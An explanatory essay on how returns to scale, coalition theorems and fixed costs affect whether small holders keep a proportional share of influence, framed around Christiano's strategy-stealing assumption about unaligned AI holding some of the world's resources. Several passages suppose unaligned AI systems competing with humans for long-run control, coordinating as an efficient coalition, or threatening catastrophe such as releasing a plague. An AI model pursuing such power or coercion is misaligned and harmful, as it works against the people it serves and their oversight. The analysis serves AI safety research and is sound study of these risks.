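# Increasing returns to scale, network effects and proportional influence

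## What does it take to keep a proportional share of influence?

Proportional influence means that a holder's share of outcomes equals its share of resources. A holder is any person, group, firm or country that controls resources it can use to gain influence, such as money, land, computers or votes. A country with a tenth of the world's wealth has proportional influence if it gets its way on about a tenth of what the world's holders compete for. Whether a holder can expect this depends largely on returns to scale, which describe how output changes when a producer multiplies all its inputs. Where large operations get more out of each unit of resources than small ones, large holders tend to end up with more than their share and small holders with less. Economists have long studied this for firms and markets. Writers on AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from advanced AI systems,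 took it up more recently because some of their arguments about the long-term future depend on the hope of a proportional share.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a much-discussed version of that hope in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposes that unaligned AI, meaning AI systems with goals that people do not share, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might then hope that humans keep 99% of the influence over the future, so that at least 99% of the universe's resources go to things humans like. This last figure is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

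The argument is based on symmetry. The humans can be divided into 99 groups with 1% each. If every group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, each of the hundred parties should end with 1% of the influence, which leaves the humans with 99%. Jessica Taylor had proved a result of this kind for simplified games in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. Outside such games, the human groups may not be as effective as the AI, so Christiano adds an assumption. For any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. "Flexible" means that the humans can decide later what to do with the influence. They need to be able to do this because they don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips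 (the stock example) already does.

The term "strategy stealing" comes from a game theory argument in which one player uses a strategy that the other could have used. Nothing is taken from the other player, and in the comments under Christiano's post, Wei Dai suggested "strategy matching" as a better name. Wei Dai also raised a difficulty: an AI that serves its users' short-term wishes might face a rival whose long-term plan neither it nor they can understand. Christiano replied that the AI need not observe the plan, since it can use whatever procedure the rival used to find the plan. This did not satisfy Wei Dai, because a person playing chess against a superhuman program can know that the program is taking the better squares and still have no answer except to hand every move to a program of their own.

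Christiano takes the assumption seriously mainly because gathering resources looks much the same whatever one wants them for. An aligned AI can make money exactly as an unaligned AI does and put it in a different bank account. He allows that some strategies are hard to copy. If people prefer to collaborate with others who share their values, this strategy works better for common values than for rare ones, so a majority can copy it from a minority but not the other way round. A parliament with obscure rules may also permit manoeuvres that favour one set of values and have no equivalent for any other.

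He considers the assumption "a good enough approximation that we can basically act as if it's true", though he does not think it is really true and concedes that no clean argument supports it. Twenty-three readers of the post recorded how probable they found his claim that the approximation is good enough. Their answers ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%. This is a small group of volunteers, but their answers suggest that many people interested in the assumption doubt it.

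Most of the doubts concern values. Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The first is that people might learn to build smart AIs without learning to align them. Another is human fragility: an AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release a plague, and humans may have no equivalent threat. In a comment, Lukas Finnveden sorted the eleven into a few families: some goals are intrinsically easier to pursue than others, real conflicts are not zero-sum, and people want other things besides long-term influence. His list mentions size itself only once, as an advantage for small groups, which have less incentive to contribute to public goods, such as a lower risk of extinction, but benefit equally when larger groups contribute.

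The argument assumes that groups of *similar* size can do the same things, so a group with 1% of resources can do whatever another group with 1% can do. That is enough for the humans in the example, who hold 99%, because they can split into 99 parts and have each part imitate the AI. If the humans held the 1% instead, their rival could also split into 99 parts, but it could choose to act as one, and the humans could not imitate a holder 99 times their size. They would keep their 1% only if the rival gained nothing from acting as one, and sometimes it clearly would gain. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for a newsletter, tied the argument to the condition that humans control a majority of resources, and added that such a majority could do better than its 99% by coordinating to shut down the unaligned systems. A small holder that hopes for proportional influence therefore has to assume that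 returns to scale are roughly constant or decreasing, while a large holder does not.

### Returns to scale and shares of influence

Suppose a producer doubles every input (workers, machines, land and materials). Returns to scale are constant if output also doubles, increasing if it more than doubles, and decreasing if it less than doubles. More generally, let *f*(*x*) be the output from a bundle of inputs *x*, and let *t* be any number greater than 1. Returns are constant when *f*(*tx*) = *t f*(*x*), increasing when *f*(*tx*) > *t f*(*x*), and decreasing when *f*(*tx*) < *t f*(*x*).

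A baker who opens a second shop just like the first, in a town just like the first, can expect constant returns. Software has increasing returns, because the cost of writing a program does not depend on how many people use it. Decreasing returns often come from the difficulty of organising people. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that coordination costs grow faster than headcount and so halt the growth of companies that would otherwise profit from getting larger. Returns to scale are defined by what happens when *all* inputs grow together. A farmer who keeps adding workers to the same field gets less and less from each because the land is fixed, but could still have constant returns to scale when adding fields as well.

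Bread and software are things a producer makes. Influence is usually something that holders compete for, so what matters is how one holder's effort compares with everyone else's. A simple formula covers this case. If holder *i* has resources *r*ᵢ, its share of the outcome is

share of *i* = *r*ᵢ^β / Σⱼ *r*ⱼ^β

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the holders, *i* included. The number β is the scale exponent. When β is 1, shares of the outcome equal shares of resources, which is proportional influence. An exponent above 1 favours large holders and an exponent below 1 favours small ones.

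If one holder has 90 units of resources and another has 10, then at β = 1 the small holder gets 10/(90 + 10), or 10%, of the influence. At β = 2 the holdings are squared, and the small holder gets 100/(8,100 + 100), about 1.2%. At β = 0.5 the formula uses their square roots, and the small holder gets 3.16/(9.49 + 3.16), or 25%. The table also includes an exponent only slightly above 1 and a second pair of holders with 99 units and 1 unit, as in Christiano's example.

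| Scale exponent β | Share of a holder with 10 against 90 | Share of a holder with 1 against 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 8.2% | 0.63% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.01% |

Increasing returns hurt a very small holder more than a moderately small one. At β = 1.1, the holder with 10 keeps more than four-fifths of its proportional share, while the holder with 1 keeps less than two-thirds. At β = 2, the holder with 10 keeps about an eighth and the holder with 1 keeps a hundredth.

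The small holder's share of influence also depends on how the other resources are divided, because increasing returns put it at a disadvantage only against larger rivals. If β is still 2 and the small holder still has 10 units, but the remaining 90 are split equally between two rivals, the small holder gets 100/4,150, or 2.4%, twice what it got against a single rival. With nine rivals of 10 units each, every holder gets 10%, whatever the value of β.

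Decreasing returns protect the small holder less than the table suggests. At β = 0.5, the holder with 90 units gets 75% if it acts as one, but 90% if it splits into nine independent parts of 10 units each. A large holder that can split without loss can therefore recover its proportional share whenever the exponent is below 1, and it stays whole whenever the exponent is above 1. The small holder keeps its 25% only if something stops the large one from splitting. In the United States Senate, for example, every state has two seats regardless of population, and California cannot split itself into several states by its own decision.

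The formula simplifies in at least two ways. It uses one exponent for holdings of every size, although an activity may have steeply increasing returns up to a certain scale and roughly constant returns beyond it. It also treats the contest as a unit-sum game, in which the shares always add up to one and whatever one player gains, the others lose. But real holders can destroy part of what they are competing for, or threaten to, and such a threat may be worth far more than the resources of the holder who makes it.

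### Differences in growth

A holder can also lose its share slowly, through a difference in growth rates. Suppose again that one holder has 90 and another has 10, and that the large holder's resources grow by 6% a year and the small holder's by 5%. After *t* years the small holder's share of all resources is

10 × 1.05^*t* / (10 × 1.05^*t* + 90 × 1.06^*t*)

which comes to about 6.5% after 50 years and 4.1% after 100. The small holder does not get poorer. After 50 years it has more than eleven times what it started with, and it has lost about a third of its share all the same.

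This process is separate from the scale exponent, which describes how resources turn into outcomes in a contest at one moment. The growth gap changes the resources that the holders bring to the contest. Either effect can occur without the other. If both holders grow at 6% and the contest has an exponent of 2, the small holder keeps its 10% of the resources forever but gets 1.2% of the outcome every time. A growth gap may also have nothing to do with size, since the large holder may save more of its income or have had better luck with its investments. The gap is evidence of increasing returns only if holders grow faster *because* they are larger.

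The two do combine when the outcome of one contest supplies the resources for the next. Suppose β is 1.1 and the holders stake everything in each round, so that a holder's share of the outcome becomes its share of the resources in the next round. A small holder that starts with 10% has 8.2% after one round and about 0.3% after ten. An exponent that only slightly reduces a small holder's share in a single contest can therefore eliminate nearly all of it over repeated contests. The loss depends on how much a holder stakes each time, and most people and countries do not stake everything they have every year.

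### Activities and holders, benefits and control

An activity can have increasing returns to scale without giving larger investors a higher rate of return. Chipmaking has strongly increasing returns, since a modern semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars and nobody could make competitive chips in a plant a thousandth of the size. But a saver who buys $2,000 of shares in the company that owns the plant earns the same percentage as a fund that buys $2 billion worth, so both have constant financial returns. Christiano similarly argues that a company of 10,000 people may be much smarter than any individual, but it uses most of its influence to earn wages and dividends for its employees and shareholders.

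Outsiders can buy into a large activity only if somebody is willing to sell. A secret weapons programme offers no shares to the public, and a family firm may not either. When outsiders can't buy in, the increasing returns go to whoever was big enough to start the activity. Even an investment that pays the same rate on every dollar may suit a large holder better, because finding it takes work. If the research costs $50,000, it uses up 5% of a fortune of $1 million but only 0.005% of a fortune of $1 billion.

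A shareholder can also receive a proportional share of the benefits without having any control. Suppose one shareholder owns 90% of a company, another owns 10%, and the company decides everything by majority vote, with one vote per share. The smaller owner receives 10% of the dividends but cannot decide anything. In the formula, the exponent is 1 for dividends but effectively infinite for votes, because the larger owner wins every vote. Lawyers and economists call these two kinds of rights cash-flow rights and control rights.

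How much this matters depends on what the owner wants. Dividends are flexible in Christiano's sense, because the owner can spend them on anything for sale, including influence somewhere else. Losing every vote may therefore matter little to an owner who cares only about accumulating resources, provided the majority pays out the profits fairly. It matters a great deal to an owner who cares about what the company builds, whom it supplies, or what risks it imposes on everyone else.

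## Whom do the theorems about coalitions protect?

Christiano's argument rests on two theorems Jessica Taylor proved about games in which players compete for shares of a fixed total. One guarantees large majorities a share close to proportional, and the other rules out any such guarantee for minorities.

### The majority's guarantee

Taylor's game has *n* players, who each choose an action from the same list. Their choices, together with some fact about the world that they may not know, determine how the shares are divided. The game is unit-sum, and nobody can get less than zero. It is also symmetric, which means that a player's shares don't depend on who they are, so two players who swap actions also swap shares.

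A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. They can also randomise together, for instance by tossing one coin and all acting on the result. If 100 players each stand for one unit of resources, a holder with 40% of the resources is a coalition of 40 players.

By Taylor's Theorem 2, a coalition with at least (*k*−1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number greater than 1, can secure at least (*k*−1)/*k* of the shares on average, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. The proof treats everyone outside the coalition as a single rival, which has at most 1/*k* of the players. The coalition can then form *k*−1 groups of the rival's size, perhaps with players left over. Each group copies the rival's policy. If the rival picks its actions at random, each group makes its own draw with the same probabilities. Including the rival, *k* groups of equal size now follow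 the same policy, so by symmetry they all expect the same number of shares. Since the shares add up to one, the rival cannot expect more than 1/*k*, and the coalition gets the rest.

A coalition with 99% of the players can form 99 groups the size of its rival, so it is guaranteed 99%. A coalition with 60% can form only one group of 40%, with 20% left over. That group does as well as the rival, so the rival gets at most half, and the coalition is guaranteed 50% rather than 60%. A coalition with 1% cannot form even one group the size of its rival, so the theorem guarantees it nothing.

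| Coalition's share of the players | Groups of the rival's size | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | nothing |
| 49% | 0 | nothing |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 60% | 1 | 50% |
| 66% | 1 | 50% |
| 67% | 2 | 66.7% |
| 75% | 3 | 75% |
| 99% | 99 | 99% |

A commenter on Taylor's post showed that the theorem is sharp, so nobody can improve on these figures without further assumptions. In a simple example, five players each pick red or blue, and those who picked the less popular colour split all the shares equally. Two players form a coalition, and one picks red and the other blue. The remaining three form another, with 60% of the players. If all three pick the same colour, they get nothing, because the only player with the other colour belongs to the pair. If they pick two of one colour and one of the other, the less popular colour has one player from each coalition, and each coalition gets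 half. So the three cannot get more than 50%, exactly their guarantee, even if they see the pair's choices before making their own. With more players and colours, the same construction limits a coalition of just under two-thirds of the players to half the shares.

In a game with seven players, a coalition of four can divide evenly between the colours, and then it gets at least two-thirds of the shares. The other three do worse because one of them has no partner to balance against.

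### Why minorities have no guarantee

For Theorem 1, Taylor constructed a game that favours majorities as strongly as possible. Each player picks a number from 1 to *k*. The players who picked the most popular number split the shares equally, and everyone else gets nothing. If there is a tie, the lower number wins. A coalition with more than half of the players can draw a number at random and have every member pick it. That number is certain to win, and each outsider has only a 1/*k* chance of guessing it and getting a share. With 51 players in the coalition, 49 outsiders and a *k* of 1,000, the outsiders together can expect less than 0.1% of the shares. Increasing *k* brings this arbitrarily close to zero.

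The 49 outsiders can follow exactly the same procedure as the majority, drawing a number of their own and all picking it, but it will almost always be a different number, picked by two fewer players. No strategy guarantees them a fixed share in this game, so no strategy can guarantee minorities some fixed share in every symmetric unit-sum game.

The majority needs to keep its number secret here. If one member tells the outsiders, all hundred players can pick the same number and get 1% each. Taylor thought it implausible that a large coalition could keep such secrets from a small one, because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. The majority's guarantee in Theorem 2 does not depend on such secrecy. The majority's members need to coordinate only within groups the size of the rival, so they never have to coordinate better than the rival does.

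Increasing returns to scale therefore do not take away a majority's guarantee, because a majority can always act as if it were small. But a minority has no way to act as if it held more units than it does. For example, under the scale-exponent formula with an exponent of 2, a holder with 40 units against 60 gets 31% if it acts as one and only 18% if it splits in half.

Copying a rival is harder in practice than in the proof, because the majority has to know the rival's policy and real opportunities depend on a group's circumstances. A group that controls a harbour can charge ships for using it, but an inland group cannot copy this. Taylor therefore suggested defining an "action" as a way of turning one's own circumstances into resources. But she did not know how one group could work out another's method well enough to copy it, and left this as an open problem.

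### Majorities that do not act together

The 99% in Christiano's example are people with different aims, and Theorem 2 applies to them only if they form coalitions. If 99 of 100 players act alone, each is a minority of 1% and has no guarantee.

Taylor's number-picking game shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are a million numbers, 98 players each pick one at random without consulting anyone, and the other two agree on a number. The chance that any of the 98 match each other is only about 0.5%, so the pair, 2% of the players, nearly always takes everything. Real people would probably do better, for instance by all picking 1 because it seems the obvious choice. Conventions of that kind let large groups act together without an organiser, but only where some choice stands out.

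A majority needs more organisation to match a larger rival. Against a rival with 1% of the world's resources, people would need groups that each control 1% and are as united as the rival. If resources were spread evenly over about eight billion people, each group would need 80 million people, roughly the population of a large country. Against a rival with a millionth of the world's resources, groups of 8,000 would be enough, and even a majority with little central organisation could form these much more easily.

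The guarantee also protects the coalition as a whole and not its individual members, so a person inside a well-protected majority may have no more protection than a person outside it. In the colour game, two of the three players in the majority can abandon the third, pick one red and one blue, and share what they win. Each pair then gets half of the shares, and the fifth player gets nothing whichever colour they pick.

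Christiano thinks the strategy-stealing assumption could fail in eleven ways. None of them is about returns to scale, but the ninth, which concerns short-term unity and coordination, comes closest. Some actors have values that are easier to state formally and reason about, and this may be especially likely for AI systems. Such actors could agree on an explicit compromise between their values and then work as one, while humans would have to work out how to govern a joint venture whose members want different things. Unaligned AIs with 1% of the resources might then form a highly efficient coalition, and humans might be unable to form 99 coalitions that match it.

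This still compares groups of equal size that differ in how united they are, whereas returns to scale would matter even if every group were perfectly united. Christiano considers size when he discusses what limits the damage. He says the problem can be no worse than the efficiency gains that a large coalition offers, and that good governance among people with different aims reduces it further. If a coalition of any size did no better than its members would separately, unity would bring no advantage.

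Christiano does not expect this to be a big problem, because he thinks people who want flexible influence have adequate ways to coordinate, such as lotteries and joint governance. He also expects groups with diverse preferences to reach roughly efficient outcomes eventually, since otherwise there would be changes that everyone preferred. Wei Dai, whom he credits with describing the ninth failure, replied under the post that this amounts to saying coordination is easy, at least in the long run. Wei Dai was unsure whether it is easy or very hard, and noted that the economist Robin Hanson considers governance hard. The disagreement matters most for large majorities, whose protection depends on coordination. Better coordination would not guarantee a minority's protection, and could hurt the minority if it helped the rest of the world combine against them.

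### Contests that are not unit-sum

Both theorems assume that the total is fixed. Wei Dai objects that this is obviously untrue of the world in general and of technological races in particular, and illustrates the objection with a small game in which at most one of two players, A and B, can win. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2, and a disaster, in which both lose, at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of disaster. If A passes, B gets the same options, except that the button now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

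We can solve the game by working backward from B's move. B would press the button if it got the chance, since 60% of 3 is 1.8 and passing is worth only 1.5. A can therefore expect 60% of 2, or 1.2, if it passes, and 1.8 if it presses. Surrendering gives A 2 for certain, so it surrenders and B wins everything. Both players have the same options, and A moves first, but A loses because it would rather see B win than risk disaster. If A copied B's recklessness, it would be worse off by its own standards.

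The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagrees about how often such cases matter. He argues that if people had almost entirely solved AI alignment, the contest would be mostly unit-sum for anyone who cares chiefly about the long-term future, because such people mainly want long-run resources, and the amount of those is fixed, with a few exceptions. Another participant in the discussion observed that most of Christiano's eleven failures have nothing to do with the unit-sum condition, and that people usually invoke the assumption to look for specific reasons it fails and to estimate how much each one matters.

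Much of the argument was about waste, because Wei Dai thinks that rival groups settling space might use up much of what they own to arrive first. Greenblatt guessed that a group could launch an enormous number of probes at close to the highest possible speed using a very small fraction of its resources, so spending more would gain little, though he said he might be wrong. Wei Dai answered that a group could spend the extra on more ships rather than faster ones, and offered a model in which two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each gets a share of the second galaxy proportional to its spending. In equilibrium both spend half of what they have, so together they end up with one and a half galaxies instead of two.

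The contest in this model is far from unit-sum, yet the players begin and finish with equal resources. If the first galaxy is instead divided 10% to 90%, the smaller player spends everything it has, wins about 32% of the second galaxy, and finishes with about 19% of all that remains. The larger player could spend more to prevent this, but it would lose more of the first galaxy than it gained of the second. A hugely wasteful contest can therefore leave shares unchanged or even increase the smaller player's share.

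Wei Dai's other example favours the large holder. Every useful activity produces entropy (roughly, disorder), which a civilisation has to put somewhere, so its remaining capacity to absorb entropy, which physicists call negentropy, limits how much it can ever do. In a 1998 message to Hanson, *Re: the ultimate refrigerator*, Dai restated Hanson's point that the maximum entropy of most ordinary matter is proportional to its mass, while a black hole's is proportional to the square of its mass. Frampton, Hsu and colleagues (2008) give the same relation for black holes and use it to explain how they can dominate the universe's entropy while making up only a small part of its energy. A civilisation that dumped its entropy in a black hole would therefore get four times the capacity from twice the matter, which is a scale exponent of 2.

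In *Fair division of blackhole negentropy*, Wei Dai worked out what a fair division would look like when value grows with the square of mass. If Alice has 3 units of mass and Bob has 2, they get 9 and 4 separately but 25 together. The Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory, gives each person the average of what they add over all the orders in which people could join. Alice adds 9 if she joins first and 21 if she joins second, so she gets 15, and Bob gets 10. These amounts are proportional to their masses, but Wei Dai confirmed in a comment that this does not hold if value grows with the cube of mass.

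A fair division helps a small holder only if the large one agrees to it. Suppose one holder has 1 unit of mass and the other has 99. Under the Shapley value, the small holder would get 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Without a deal, it gets 1 and the large holder gets 9,801. Cooperating therefore adds 198 for them to divide, which is up to 198 times what the small holder gets alone but only about 2% of what the large one does. The small holder needs the deal far more, so it may have to accept much less than 1% to get it.

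Threats can work in the opposite direction. In one of Christiano's examples, 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is. Greenblatt's main exception to the unit-sum picture is of the same kind. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process, might let someone with very few resources destroy everything. The majority could split into 99 groups and have each make the same threat, but this would not protect it from a minority that cares less about whether the world survives.

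## When is a project too large for a small holder?

A small holder can fall short of its share even if nobody threatens it or combines against it, because many activities cost a lot to start. A newspaper has to pay its reporters whether it prints ten copies or a million. Economists call this a fixed cost because it doesn't change with the amount produced.

### Average cost and efficient size

Suppose a producer pays a fixed cost *F* to start and then *c* for each unit. If it makes *q* units, each one costs on average

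average cost = *F*/*q* + *c*

If the fixed cost *F* is 100 and each unit adds a cost *c* of 1, ten units cost 110 altogether, or 11 each. The unit cost falls to 2 at 100 units and to 1.10 at 1,000 units.

| Budget | Units | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | – |
| 110 | 10 | 11 |
| 200 | 100 | 2 |
| 1,100 | 1,000 | 1.10 |
| 11,000 | 10,900 | 1.01 |

A fixed cost severely handicaps holders whose budgets are not much larger than the cost and hardly affects the rest. A holder with 1,100 has ten times the money of a holder with 110 and makes a hundred times as much, so the scale exponent between those budgets is 2. A holder with 11,000 has ten times the money of the holder with 1,100 but makes only 10.9 times as much, so the exponent is about 1.04.

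The minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which average cost is close to its lowest level. On this curve, average cost approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the minimum efficient scale depends on what counts as close. It is 1,000 units if we accept an average cost 10% above 1, 2,000 units for 5%, and 10,000 units for 1%.

A holder can be too small even if it can pay the fixed cost. If producers of 1,000 units sell them at 1.10 each, a holder with 200 can start up and make 100 units, but it will sell them for only 110 in total.

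A market is a natural monopoly when one producer can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Every market with this cost curve meets that definition, because a second producer would have to pay the fixed cost again. That raises the total cost from 200 to 300 in a market for 100 units, but by only 0.1% in a market for 100,000 units, where customers might gladly pay the difference to have a choice of suppliers.

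### Indivisible projects

An indivisible project yields nothing unless its whole cost is paid. For example, a bridge that is nine-tenths built carries no traffic. A holder that cannot pay the whole cost therefore gets nothing, whereas with an ordinary fixed cost it might still make a few units at a high cost each.

Suppose each project requires 10 units of resources, and one holder has 10 units and another has 90. The small holder can complete one project and the large holder nine, exactly in proportion to their resources. If each project requires 11 units instead, the large holder can still complete eight, but the small holder can't complete any. No single scale exponent describes this, because a slight increase in the requirement reduces the small holder's share from proportional to zero.

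Thresholds occasionally favour the smaller holder. If each project requires 10 units of resources and the two holders have 10 and 19, each completes one project, and the larger holder has 9 units it cannot use.

A holder below the threshold may be able to save, borrow, or share the cost with others. Saving works well for a bridge, which is just as useful if built ten years later. It doesn't help much if the first holder to finish takes most of the benefit.

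### Why large plants cost less per unit

Some economies of scale come from geometry. A closed cubic tank with sides of length *s* holds *s*³, and making it takes 6*s*² of sheet metal and 12*s* of welding. Doubling *s* gives eight times the capacity for four times the metal and twice the welding. *Applying Scaling Laws in Process Engineering*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives the general relation that area grows with volume to the power of two-thirds.

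Engineers use a similar "six-tenths rule" to estimate the cost of equipment. If one machine has *k* times the capacity of another of the same type, it costs about *k*^0.6 times as much. Doubling the capacity raises the cost by about 52%, and a tenfold increase raises it about fourfold. *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Non-Linear Scale Effects* (Lipsey, 2017) reports figures from Dudley Jackson for 288 types of equipment. The average exponent was 0.656, at which doubling the capacity raises the cost by 58%. The standard deviation was 0.27, so the saving varies a great deal between types.

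If cost grows with capacity to the power of 0.6, capacity grows with spending to the power of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Suppose two holders with 10 and 90 units of money each buy one machine. The small holder gets only 2.5% of their combined capacity. Returns keep increasing like this only as long as larger machines keep working. A bigger tank may need thicker walls, and Lipsey points out that if thickness grew in proportion to the length of the sides, the metal needed would grow as fast as the capacity. At some size it makes more sense to build a second machine than a larger one, and beyond that size returns are roughly constant.

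New technology can also lower the efficient size. A large steam engine loses less heat for each unit of power than a small one, which is one reason steam-powered factories were much larger than the water-powered factories they replaced. Larger electric motors have no comparable advantage over smaller ones, except at very small sizes. According to Lipsey, the switch to electricity therefore helped small manufacturers of parts become efficient.

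Large producers also need proportionally smaller reserves. Suppose a shop's weekly sales typically vary by 10 units from the average, and the shop keeps 20 extra units in stock to be safe. A hundred separate shops would keep 2,000. If one company owns them all and the shops' sales vary independently, it can get the same protection from 200 units in a central warehouse, because most of the variations cancel out. The saving is much smaller if sales at all the shops rise and fall together, as they may in a recession.

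Specialisation can also favour large producers. In Adam Smith's pin factory, workers split pin-making into about eighteen operations, and each does one or a few. *A Note on Indivisibilities, Specialization, and Economies of Scale* (Edwards and Starr, 1987) argues that this advantage exists only because labour is indivisible or cannot move freely between tasks. If labour could be divided and moved freely, a lone worker could spend an eighteenth of the day on each operation and make as many pins per hour as a member of a large team. But workers lose time when they change tasks, and they have to train for each one. If every worker can do only one task, a workshop of ten people cannot use an eighteen-task method.

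### Is indivisibility the only source?

Some economists have traced all economies of scale to indivisibility. Joe Bain, who did much of the early work on measuring efficient size, wrote in *Economies of Scale*, a 1960s encyclopedia article, that a plant would have no economies of scale if all its inputs could be divided as finely as one liked. Tjalling Koopmans wrote that he had not found one example of increasing returns that did not involve an indivisible commodity. Even an oil pipeline, which can be any width, has to run the whole distance before it delivers any oil.

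Nicholas Kaldor originally agreed with Koopmans but later changed his mind. He argued that pipes are not indivisible, since manufacturers can make them in a continuous range of widths, yet wider pipes still carry more for the material used because of their geometry. Edwards and Starr accept that this may be an exception for equipment, but their argument about labour does not depend on it.

Lipsey thinks much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether someone can cut up an existing machine with whether someone can build a smaller one. Half an aircraft carries no passengers, but a manufacturer can build a small aircraft. Cutting up an aircraft ruins it whatever its size, so the fact that it can't be cut up doesn't explain why costs fall over some ranges of output and not others. A minimum buildable size can explain this pattern, but only for producers too small to use the smallest version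 fully. Other economists define a process as indivisible if it cannot shrink without becoming less efficient, but this makes Koopmans's claim true by definition, so it explains nothing.

Lipsey has the stronger argument, because the cost of a tank per unit of capacity keeps falling as tanks grow far beyond the smallest size anyone can build. The distinction matters to small holders because a minimum buildable size can exclude them completely, whereas with geometric economies of scale they can still take part at a higher cost per unit.

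### Measuring the minimum efficient scale

Economists have measured efficient size in three main ways. One is to rely on the technical judgement of people who build and run plants, which produces what economists call engineering estimates. Bain did this in the early 1950s by sending questionnaires to managers in twenty American manufacturing industries and following up with interviews. He estimated that an efficient flour mill needed between 0.1% and 0.5% of national capacity, while an efficient typewriter factory needed between 10% and 30%.

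Many products are too expensive to transport across a whole country, so comparing a plant with the national market can make it look small. Bain therefore used the largest regional market for industries that make such products and the national market for the rest.

| Share of the market supplied by one efficient plant | Number of industries |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | 5 |
| 2.5% to 5% | 3 |
| 5% to 7.5% | 6 |
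| 10% to 15% | 4 |
| 15% to 25% | 2 |

How much costs rise below the efficient size matters as much as the efficient size itself. Plants a quarter to half the efficient size had significantly higher costs in only about 40% of the industries. Taking both into account, Bain judged economies of scale in plants to be very important in two industries (cars and typewriters), moderately important in five (including cement and steel) and relatively unimportant in nine. He could not classify the other four.

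George Stigler judged which sizes of firm are efficient by looking at which ones succeed, rather than by asking managers. His survivor method, set out in *The Economies of Scale* (1958), sorts an industry's firms into size classes at two dates. If a class has gained market share, its size is presumably efficient. Stigler and Bain reached similar results for steel, in which the smallest efficient firm made about 2% of national output. Rogers, in a later working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, applied the survivor method to conventional steel mills that make over a million tons a year. The results were consistent with an earlier engineering estimate of 6 million tons a year for the smallest efficient mill.

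Agreement between such different methods is reassuring, but firms can gain market share for reasons unrelated to their costs. *Optimum Plant Size in United Kingdom Industries* (1973) gives this as the main criticism of survivor estimates. The criticism may apply to tobacco. *Economies of Scale in Tobacco Manufacture, 1897–1910* (Burns, 1983) found that an efficient factory often had to produce close to 10% of American output, and concludes that lower costs motivated the industry's consolidation. But a single trust dominated the industry for most of this period, and a trust can fill its large factories by buying competitors and closing their factories.

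The remaining method fits a statistical curve, called a cost function, to the recorded costs of plants or firms of different sizes. But accounts are a poor guide to efficiency. Someone who buys a very profitable factory pays extra for the expected profits, so the books show a high cost of capital even though the factory is no less efficient. Plants also differ in age, wages and products. Bain rejected several studies that seemed to show small plants doing as well as large ones, arguing that they misinterpreted defective cost data and irrelevant profit data.

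### Do costs stop falling?

If average cost is flat above a fairly small size, all holders above that size have roughly constant returns, and the largest has no advantage over the others. Bain's results mostly support this pattern for American manufacturing. Among twelve industries with suitable data, owning several efficient plants brought no saving in six and a saving of 2% to 4% in the rest. Many dominant firms were four to twenty times as large as efficiency required, or larger. Bain also found no systematic evidence that very large firms had higher costs, so the difficulty of coordinating them did not effectively limit their size.

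*Efficient Size and Firm Concentration* (Pollock, 2005) summarises a 1990 review by Scherer and Ross, which also found that firms of widely different sizes were about equally efficient, and that a few firms controlled more of American manufacturing than economies of scale could justify.

The curve may not be flat. Economists have studied plants much more than whole firms, and *Scale Economies in the Multiplant Firm* (Beckenstein, 1975) objects to the habit of dismissing the advantages of owning several plants as vague or absent. Some costs, such as those of designing a car, testing a drug or training an AI model, belong to the firm and not to any one plant. Lipsey shows that a firm with such costs can keep lowering its average cost indefinitely, even if it grows only by adding identical plants. These costs were probably less important in the industries Bain studied than in software or pharmaceuticals.

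A saving of 2% to 4% may also matter more than it seems. If a firm sells its product for 100 and spends 90 on making it, a 3% cost saving raises its profit from 10 to 12.7. If the firm reinvests its profits, it could then grow noticeably faster than its competitors.

The economists were mostly asking whether society needs large firms, so they could ignore some of the advantages of size. A large buyer, for example, can often force its suppliers to accept lower prices. This saves society nothing, because the suppliers lose what the buyer gains, so Bain separates such "strictly pecuniary" economies from real ones. But both kinds count equally toward a holder's share of influence. The evidence that large firms are no more efficient therefore does not show that they have no advantage.

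### Chip factories

Chipmaking is very unlike the typical industry in Bain's sample. A factory for the most advanced chips costs roughly $20 billion, much of it for equipment. The lithography machines that print the finest patterns cost around $200 million or more each, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. In March 2025 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC put its planned investment in Arizona at $165 billion, for six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre.

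Around 2000, more than twenty companies made chips with the most advanced technology of the time. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still do so for processors, although Rapidus, a Japanese company with government support, is trying to join them. Each new generation of chips also requires years of research before any factory can produce it. A company with several factories can spread the cost of this research over all of them, so it has an advantage over a company with a single efficient plant.

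A holder who can easily afford a project may still reject it if the market is too small to make it profitable. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its most advanced process because it did not expect the sales to justify the cost, although its owner, an Abu Dhabi government investment company, could have paid for a new factory many times over. A government that wants a weapon or a secure supply of chips, however, may go ahead without expecting a profit.

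### The threshold and the holder's resources

Whether a holder can attempt a project depends on the project's cost relative to the holder's wealth, and the project's share of its market is a poor guide to this. Suppose a town's water network and an efficient flour mill each cost $50 million. A medium-sized pension fund could buy either, and almost no family could, even though the network has its whole market and the mill has less than 1% of its own.

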